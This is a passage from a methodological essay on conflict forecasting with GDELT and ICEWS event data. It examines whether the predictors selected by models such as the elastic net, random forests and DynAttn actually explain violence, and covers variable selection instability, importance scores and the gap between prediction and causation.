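Attinà and colleagues then looked for groups of countries with similar predictors. They sorted the variables into categories by source and content, such as non-violent events from GDELT, and recorded whether each country's model had used each category. They grouped the countries with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each country to the nearest of several group averages, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing. They found eight clusters, which they combined into five:

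| Countries | Categories that predicted deaths |
|---|---|
| Senegal, Sudan | Political institutions; also non-violent events in Senegal |
| Egypt, Mauritania, Rwanda | Structural conditions; also political institutions in Egypt and Rwanda, and non-violent events in Egypt |
| Chad, Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, South Sudan, Tunisia | Structural conditions and non-violent events; also democracy in Tunisia |
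| Algeria, Angola, Burkina Faso, Central African Republic, Ghana, Mozambique | Past violence and structural conditions; political institutions except in Burkina Faso; non-violent events in Mozambique and the Central African Republic |
| Cameroon, DR Congo, Kenya, Libya, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Somalia, Uganda | Structural conditions, political institutions and non-violent events, along with various measures of violence |

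Non-violent events from GDELT were predictors in 19 of the 26 countries. Past fighting was not a predictor in eight of these: Senegal, Egypt and the six countries in the third row. These eight are the most interesting for the argument about explanation, because event data seem to describe something there that a record of deaths would miss. But seven months ahead, GDELT raised the error in Egypt and Chad and made no difference in the other six.

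The clusters also contradict the country readings. They list GDELT events as predictors in Nigeria, where the model kept none according to those readings, and omit them in Rwanda, where it kept one. For Senegal they list political institutions instead of the World Bank indicators. They also give a category the same weight whether the model used it for two years or for the whole period. Attinà and colleagues present the clusters only as an illustration, and relying on them for any particular country would be unwise.

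### The order of events

The GDELT series in this model are monthly totals without actors or order, so they leave out most of what makes event data distinctive. If police in Kano arrested opposition supporters and protesters rioted in the same month, the arrests may have provoked the riot or been a response to it, depending on which came first. The monthly totals would be the same either way. Death counts and structural variables would probably show neither event.

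*Kickoff to Conflict* (D'Orazio and Yonamine, 2015) uses ICEWS to count events between the Indonesian government and rebels during the 13 weeks before a conflict began in early 2002. There were five events of material conflict in the first two weeks, none in the next seven and 12 in the last four. Verbal cooperation, which includes negotiations, also increased, from seven events in the first ten weeks to nine in the last three. The two sides were therefore talking more as they fought more, whereas a count of deaths would show only the fighting.

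D'Orazio and Yonamine found no standard path to conflict across Asia, nor had they found one in their earlier study with Schrodt. This gives some support to studying each country separately. It also makes explanations harder to check, because researchers can't look for the same path to war elsewhere. Some conflicts began without any change in recorded events, so ICEWS shows no build-up to them.

### Who acts against whom

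Iliev, Bet Younadam and Kinne (2024) made fuller use of event data in *Verbal attacks on terrorist groups increase violence against civilians*. They asked how the Islamic State (ISIS) responded when foreign governments threatened or condemned it. To answer this, they needed records of both words and violence that showed who acted, against whom and on which day.

They took five daily counts from ICEWS for January 2014 to April 2020. Two measured what governments did to ISIS, verbally and by force. The other three measured ISIS's attacks on civilians, its attacks on armed forces and its threats. Their basic model predicts all five counts from their values on earlier days:

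Yₜ = A₁Yₜ₋₁ + A₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + εₜ

Here Yₜ contains the five counts for day t, A₁, A₂ and so on are matrices of the estimated effects of earlier days, and εₜ is whatever the model didn't predict. Verbal attacks by governments helped predict ISIS's attacks on civilians even after the model accounted for ISIS's own recent behaviour. Attacks on civilians also helped predict verbal attacks, as one would expect.

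They then added assumptions about which actions could affect others on the same day, comparing six sets and focusing on the one that fitted best. With that set, attacks on civilians rose most two days after a verbal attack and stayed higher for about another two weeks. At the peak, there was one extra attack on civilians for about every three verbal attacks, compared with one for every ten military actions against ISIS.

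Iliev and colleagues think that ISIS took verbal attacks as a sign that governments didn't believe it was strong, and attacked civilians to prove otherwise. If so, the effect should be largest while ISIS was still building its reputation, and it was. ISIS carried out one extra attack on civilians for every 1.7 verbal attacks in 2014–2015 and one for every 11.6 in 2016–2017, with almost no response after that. Expressions of disapproval had the largest effect, and routine steps such as opening investigations had one of the smallest. Iliev and colleagues found the same basic pattern for Al-Qaeda in Iraq and Boko Haram.

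Repeated news reports of the same attack could produce some of this result. Governments often condemn ISIS just after an attack. If newspapers are still describing that attack two days later and the software codes it as a new one, condemnations will seem to lead to attacks. Iliev and colleagues considered related problems, such as follow-up attacks and campaigns lasting several days, and reported that adding many control variables made little difference. But control variables can't remove duplicates from the count of attacks. Still, the explanation that condemnations lead to attacks is specific, and other researchers can test it with event data, which they couldn't do with income figures or monthly death tolls.

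### Opposition groups in Thailand

Researchers can also use event data to work out how a government's opponents relate to each other. *Antigovernment networks in civil conflicts* (Metternich, Dorff and colleagues, 2013) does this for Thailand, where structural models had predicted too little conflict. Of the countries where a civil conflict began between 1991 and 2004, only Russia was richer than Thailand. Thailand had both a separatist conflict in the south and a struggle between supporters and opponents of Thaksin Shinawatra, the prime minister whom the army overthrew in 2006.

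Metternich and colleagues argue that opposition groups with similar aims are tempted to let each other do the fighting, because each would benefit if the other won. Groups with little in common have to fight for themselves. In their model, a group's effort is

eᵢ = max(0, 1 − δ × total effort of the groups linked to i)

where δ measures how much a group benefits from its allies' efforts. Take three groups and δ = 0.8. If all three are linked, each makes an effort of about 0.38, for a total of 1.15. If two of them break their link but both remain linked to the third, those two each make a full effort of 1 and the third makes none. The total rises to 2, so a more divided opposition produces more conflict.

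To test this, they used ICEWS to track 24 groups from 2001 to 2010. A group joined the opposition network when its hostile interactions with the government outnumbered its cooperative ones. Cooperative events between groups over the previous 36 months provided the links. Metternich and colleagues then summarised each month's network with its lowest eigenvalue, a number from matrix algebra that is -1 for the three fully linked groups above and -1.41 after the break. (It isn't a general measure of division, since three groups with no links at all would have a value of 0 and a total effort of 3. But in simulations with the Thai networks, lower values did go with more effort.)

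Lower values of the network measure tended to come before months with more conflict between the government and the opposition, as the theory predicts and contrary to the common view that united movements fight harder. The measure also improved predictions a little. A model that included it placed 48 months in the correct quarter of the range of conflict, compared with 43 for a model without it. In forecasts for 2010, the model with the measure did better in 8 of 12 months. If the two models were equally good, it would do better in at least that many months about 19% of the time by chance. The number of conflict events also came from ICEWS, so the study has no independent measure of violence. The study offers a possible reason why a fairly rich country had so much conflict, based on relationships that structural variables don't record.

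### Measuring peacefulness from the news

In *Understanding peacefulness through the world news*, Voukelatou, Miliou and colleagues (2021) used GDELT to explain individual estimates of a country's peacefulness rather than a whole conflict. They estimated the Global Peace Index, a yearly score from 1 (most peaceful) to 5 that combines 23 indicators of conflict, safety and militarisation. For each of 163 countries, they fitted models to monthly GDELT counts of many kinds of event and forecast the index one to six months ahead. XGBoost performed best overall.

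They explained the estimates with SHAP, a method that calculates how much each variable contributes to the difference between a particular estimate and the model's average estimate. Suppose the average is 2.0, and the estimate is 2.3 using only the number of bombings, 2.1 using only the number of protests, and 2.6 using both. Bombings add 0.3 if they are included first and 0.5 if they are included second, so SHAP gives them the average, 0.4. Protests get 0.2 by the same calculation, and the two add up to the full difference of 0.6.

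SHAP was most useful for finding out why an estimate was wrong. In October 2018, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, but the model for Saudi Arabia rated the country much more peaceful that month than the index did. SHAP traced the error largely to jumps in two event types, economic cooperation and appeals for aid. The articles behind them discussed whether the killing would hurt oil markets and business ties, and reported calls for a United Nations inquiry. A user of the model could therefore see that the apparent improvement wasn't real.

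A similar error for Yemen in June 2018 is harder to judge. GDELT recorded 55 telephone discussions, compared with the usual 14, and the model rated the month as more peaceful than the index did. The United Arab Emirates had paused an offensive that month because of UN-led talks, so Voukelatou and colleagues suggest that the model may have detected a real improvement. The index can't be used to check this, because it comes out once a year and they filled in the months between with a straight line. They also warn that the variables SHAP identifies as driving an estimate need not be causes of peace or violence.

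## Whether a selected predictor explains anything

Attinà and colleagues present the variables that their model selects as a description of what drives each conflict. When the model for Cameroon selects GDELT's count of threats, a reader could conclude any of three different things:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Armed groups or officials made many threats | The articles behind the GDELT records |
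| Counts of threats help to predict deaths | Smaller errors on new data when the model includes the counts |
| Threats led to more deaths | A comparison of months that differ in threats but are otherwise alike |

The model's selection of a predictor is evidence only for the claim about prediction, not for whether people made threats. For example, the model for Nigeria kept no GDELT series, but that doesn't mean there were no threats in Nigeria.

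A good predictor also need not be a cause. Suppose we observe an army for 100 months, and it launches an offensive after 20 of them. It usually issues threats beforehand, so threats help predict deaths, but only the offensives affect the number of deaths.

| Type of month | Months | Followed by a rise in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive follows, threats | 16 | 12 |
| Offensive follows, no threats | 4 | 3 |
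| No offensive, threats | 10 | 1 |
| No offensive, no threats | 70 | 7 |

Deaths rise after 13 of the 26 months with threats (50%) and after 10 of the 74 without (14%), so a model should select the count of threats as a predictor. But whether or not the army made threats, deaths rise 75% of the time when an offensive follows and 10% of the time when none does, so persuading the army to stop making threats would not save any lives.

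Attinà and colleagues call the selected variables "predictors" in some places and "drivers" or "determinants" in others. Their results are easier to defend if read more modestly, as description. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, calls a model descriptive if it summarises how variables vary together without relying on a theory of causes. Shmueli (2019), in *To Explain, To Predict, or To Describe?*, adds that such a model should fit well and that the fit should generalise to the wider population. Read this way, the model for Cameroon shows only that threats and later deaths tended to go together. Even that claim holds only if the model selects roughly the same variables when the data change slightly.

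### Two nearly identical series

Selection is often unstable when predictors are closely correlated. The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess showed this in 2017 by fitting the LASSO to different parts of the same dataset. The predictions were about equally good each time, but the selected variables changed.

Suppose GDELT's counts of threats and political demands are correlated at 0.95, and each has a true correlation of 0.29 with later deaths. In 320 months of data, chance alone will typically make the two estimated correlations differ by about 0.02. Suppose the estimates are 0.30 for threats and 0.28 for demands. If the LASSO's penalty lowers a lone coefficient by 0.1, it gives threats a coefficient of 0.20 and drops demands. If the estimates were swapped, it would keep demands and drop threats. The forecasts would be nearly the same, but an analyst would write about demands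 instead of threats.

Attinà and colleagues chose the elastic net partly to avoid this problem, and it helps. With λ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, it keeps both series, with coefficients of 0.16 for threats and 0.03 for demands. Over many samples of 320 independent months, the LASSO would drop one of the two series about 59% of the time, and the elastic net about 15% of the time. But if the estimated correlations were swapped, the elastic net's coefficients would swap too, so threats would still look five times as important as demands only by chance. Only the sum of the coefficients, about 0.19, would stay the same. An analyst could therefore draw a conclusion about hostile statements in general, but not about threats in particular.

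Attinà and colleagues write in a footnote that their model drops a series if a similar one predicts better. This does no harm to a forecast. According to a forecasting textbook that Shmueli quotes, correlated predictors are a problem only for someone who wants to interpret individual coefficients or isolate one variable's contribution. Readers of the heatmaps have this problem because they want to know what each variable contributes.

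The heatmaps also make selection look more stable than it is. Attinà and colleagues note that a variable's effect tends to last for several months, and interpret this as structure that the model has detected. But they fit each month's model to all the earlier months, so two consecutive models share all but one of roughly 300 months of data, and a chance correlation would also last for several months. When a variable suddenly disappears, the cause of the conflict may not have changed, because one more month of data can be enough to make the model select a similar series instead.

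### Predictors that make forecasts worse

A variable that fits the past by chance tends to make new forecasts worse. The model's predictors included non-violent events from GDELT in 19 countries. In forecasts seven months ahead, adding GDELT lowered the error in three of these countries (Niger, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda), raised it in ten and made no difference in six. One would expect this pattern if the model had often selected noise.

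The best defence is Shmueli's point that a true model can forecast worse than a false one, because a real effect can be too weak to be worth estimating from limited data. A real signal can also be redundant. In a competition to predict how Netflix users would rate films, the team that later shared the grand prize found that data on each film, such as its actors and director, didn't improve a well-tuned model that already used the users' other ratings. The team still thought this data explained some of what users did. GDELT's information about a conflict could likewise be real but already covered by the record of past deaths.

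The model's selection of threats was the main evidence that they were important in Cameroon, and the test on new data didn't support it. The loss of accuracy doesn't show that threats were unimportant, but anyone who still wants to include them in the explanation needs a reason from outside the model. Shmueli notes that medical researchers commonly keep smoking in models of health conditions even when its effect isn't statistically significant, because they have strong theoretical grounds for including it. Attinà and colleagues don't give a comparable reason for any particular GDELT series.

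They also defend GDELT in two inconsistent ways. A reviewer criticised the order of their class weights, and they replied that forecasting models are judged mainly by performance, while conceding that the same flaw would bias an explanatory model. But when GDELT made performance worse, they replied that it helped with explanation.

### Reports of threats and actual threats

Shmueli argues that prediction and explanation differ because data are imperfect measures of the things a theory is about. A theory might say that threats lead to violence, but GDELT counts news reports of threats. One of the five versions of each series weights events by how often the media mentioned them. If reporters arrive when they expect fighting, reports of threats will increase before deaths do, even if nobody is making more threats.

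This may help forecasters. Chadefaux's newspaper index gave early warning of wars by counting articles, whatever actions they described. But "journalists expected trouble" is a different explanation from "the government threatened its opponents". Researchers could try to separate the two by adding the total number of GDELT records for the country as another predictor. If the model then stopped selecting threats, the threat counts had probably been serving as a measure of news coverage.

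### What importance scores measure

Attinà and colleagues made their forecasts with the elastic net but ranked the selected variables with a random forest, so the rankings come from a model that didn't make the forecasts. The heatmaps also don't show direction, so a red cell for threats could mean that deaths rose after threats or that they fell. The elastic net's coefficients would have shown the direction.

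The scores are also relative, so the most important variable in a month is shown in red even if it predicts almost nothing. Rwanda's model used only one variable at a time, so that variable was automatically the most important.

In the study of disputes between states, Herlé used a different kind of score and is frank about its weaknesses. The score measures how much a variable helps a model's decision trees to separate disputes from peace in the data used to fit them. Variables with many different values tend to score higher because a tree has more places to split them. The distance between two capitals can be split at thousands of points, but a shared border at only one. A shared border still ranked as the most important predictor of ongoing disputes, which is fairly convincing because the bias works against it. The same bias makes a high rank for distance much less convincing.

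Random forests also split importance among correlated variables. Six similar event counts with a combined importance of 0.30 might each score 0.05 and rank below a structural variable that scores 0.10. Herlé used 268 event counts and 11 structural variables, so this splitting could partly explain why the event counts ranked low. It probably isn't the full explanation, because most structural variables also ranked higher in XGBoost, which is less prone to this problem.

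Herlé declined to combine the two methods' rankings for the start of disputes because the models forecast it too poorly. Herlé was following the statistician Leo Breiman, who held that conclusions about how a model works are only as sound as the model's fit. This rule would have been useful in the 2022 study too.

### Reading countries whose forecasts ignored the predictors

GDELT made no difference to the forecast error seven months ahead in 18 countries. Eight of these are among the nine countries for which Attinà and colleagues used a historical average. The other ten are among the 26 countries whose predictors they interpret: Angola, Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Ghana, Mauritania, Rwanda, Senegal, South Sudan and Tunisia.

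The LASSO also had the same errors, so the selected predictors in these ten countries probably had almost no effect on the forecasts seven months ahead. Attinà and colleagues suggest instead that their model had become a LASSO in Rwanda and Senegal, but it can't have, because they fixed the mix of the two penalties at half each for every country.

The clearest case is Rwanda, where a single GDELT series supposedly produced the forecasts until mid-2018, halfway through the test period. Removing it should have changed the error, but the error stayed at 0.483. Attinà and colleagues conclude that they could include event data without making the forecasts worse. It seems more likely that the error stayed the same because the series had no effect on the forecasts. In Senegal, the model used data on threats only in 2014 and 2015, before the test period began, so the test can't show whether they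 helped.

Nigeria has the opposite problem. Its model kept no GDELT series, yet the error was 1.332 with GDELT and 1.325 without it, so some of its forecasts probably did use GDELT. The researchers fitted a separate model for each forecast horizon, so this contradiction, and those between the country readings and the clusters, may arise because the tables and clusters draw on different horizons. If so, Senegal, for example, would need one explanation for violence two months ahead and another for violence seven months ahead.

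Niger and the Democratic Republic of Congo are the best candidates for an explanation based on event data. In both, the model selected GDELT events, and adding GDELT lowered the error, by 3.6% and 4.7% respectively. Attinà and colleagues don't discuss either country in detail.

### When a forecast supports an explanation

Attinà and colleagues treat accuracy and interpretability as a trade-off. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) argue in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* that the two are complements when researchers evaluate an explanation. If threats lead to violence, a model that includes data on threats should usually forecast violence better than one that doesn't. If it doesn't forecast better, that is some evidence against the explanation, though weak evidence when there are few data.

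Shmueli similarly holds that an explanatory model need not be the best forecaster but should have some predictive power, and that researchers can compare theories by how well their models predict. Predictive models can also reveal patterns that no theory had suggested. This seems the best use for the heatmaps. They can suggest that threats mattered in Cameroon, and researchers can then test the idea with other evidence.

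In a later paper, Hofman, Watts and others call for a harder test, which they name integrative modelling. The Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, which Watts directs, describes this as using causal relationships to predict outcomes not yet observed. Hofman and his colleagues write that such work is rare, and they recommend testing models in new settings and registering predictive analyses in advance.

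With event data, a researcher could test a relationship between events and deaths in Niger by using it to forecast deaths in Burkina Faso, or in Niger after a change of government. A chance correlation would probably fail this test, and so would one that depended on how the press covers Niger. Attinà and colleagues did not run such a test, because they fitted each country's model to that country alone. The study of opposition groups in Thailand came closer, because before looking at the forecasts the researchers had a theory that implied which kinds of network should produce more conflict.

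### Better tests of a selected predictor

Several checks would make an interpretation of a forecasting model more believable, and the simplest need no new data. Researchers could resample the months many times, refit the model each time and report how often it selects each variable. They should resample blocks of consecutive months, because neighbouring months resemble each other. Threats would deserve discussion if the model for Cameroon selected them in 90 of 100 samples, but not if it selected them in only 30, unless similar series took their place in the other 70.

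Researchers could also remove variables one at a time. Attinà and colleagues removed all 100 GDELT series together, which can't reveal one useful series among 99 poor ones. But removing single variables can also miss useful ones. In the example of threats and demands, removing either series and refitting the model would barely increase the error, because the model would use the other instead. Researchers therefore also need to remove groups of similar series, and measure the error on new data each time.

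Comparing the predictors with the history of the conflict can help if researchers decide beforehand what they expect to find. If Cameroon's threats in 2015 came from the war with Boko Haram, the articles that reported them should mention Boko Haram or the army, and most should date from before the deaths the threats are supposed to predict. Without such a rule, researchers can make almost any list of predictors sound plausible. Tunisia, for example, is one of the ten countries where the predictors hardly affected the forecasts, yet Attinà and colleagues write that democracy helped to predict conflict there, "perhaps unsurprisingly".

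To show that threats cause deaths, researchers would have to rule out other reasons why the two go together. One method from economics uses the LASSO for this, once to find variables that predict deaths and again to find variables that predict threats. An ordinary regression of deaths on threats then includes every variable from either list. In the army example, plans for an offensive would be on both lists, and including them would make the apparent effect of threats disappear. A single LASSO for deaths might have dropped the plans and kept the threats. But the method works only if somebody has recorded the plans, and armies usually keep them secret.

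### DynAttn's gates, ablations and elasticities

DynAttn, the later forecasting system by Iacus and colleagues, fixes some of these problems. It uses the same gates at every horizon, so it can't select one set of predictors for two months ahead and another for seven. It also measures importance in the model that makes the forecasts, by setting one variable's gate to zero at a time and calculating how much the squared error changes.

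It also estimates the direction of each effect, using an elasticity:

elasticity = average of (forecast after a 10% increase in the variable − original forecast) / original forecast

If a 10% increase in a variable raises the forecast from 50 deaths to 52, the elasticity is 4%.

These measures are better than a ranking from a second model, but they have their own problems. DynAttn doesn't refit the model after closing a gate, so the error may rise even if another variable could have supplied the same information. The ablation score also averages relative changes, so small errors can dominate it. If removing a variable raises the squared error from 1 to 9 in one month and lowers it from 1,000,000 to 810,000 in another, the changes are +800% and -19%. Their average is about +390%, even though the total error fell.

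Calculating the elasticity involves raising one variable by 10% while holding the others fixed, which can produce impossible data, such as more deaths six months ago but the same total for the past year. In the formula as Iacus and colleagues write it, the 10% increase also applies to standardised values, for which zero is the average. A below-average value of -1 would become -1.1, which is a decrease.

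Some of the results show that a predictor can be useful without explaining a conflict. Ukraine's forecasts responded most strongly to life expectancy, which is not a plausible explanation for the war there, and Mexico's and Rwanda's responded most strongly to how efficiently industry uses water. Because such indicators change slowly, the model may have used them to distinguish recent years from earlier ones.

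The sizes of these effects are also hard to judge. Iacus and colleagues write that Rwanda's forecast error would have been 40% higher without data on stunted growth in children. But they divided each country's values by its largest value to chart these results. If the 40% comes from the chart, it means 40% of the largest effect in Rwanda, which could itself be tiny.

Iacus and colleagues warn against confusing predictive relevance with causal importance. Yet they call climate stress a "first-order driver" of deaths in the Sahel because drought and rainfall indicators had large gates there. The large gates show only that the model relied on these indicators, which may have helped it predict deaths by tracking the time of year. Armed groups may move and fight more in certain seasons for reasons unrelated to drought, and one of the indicators with a large gate marks the growing season.
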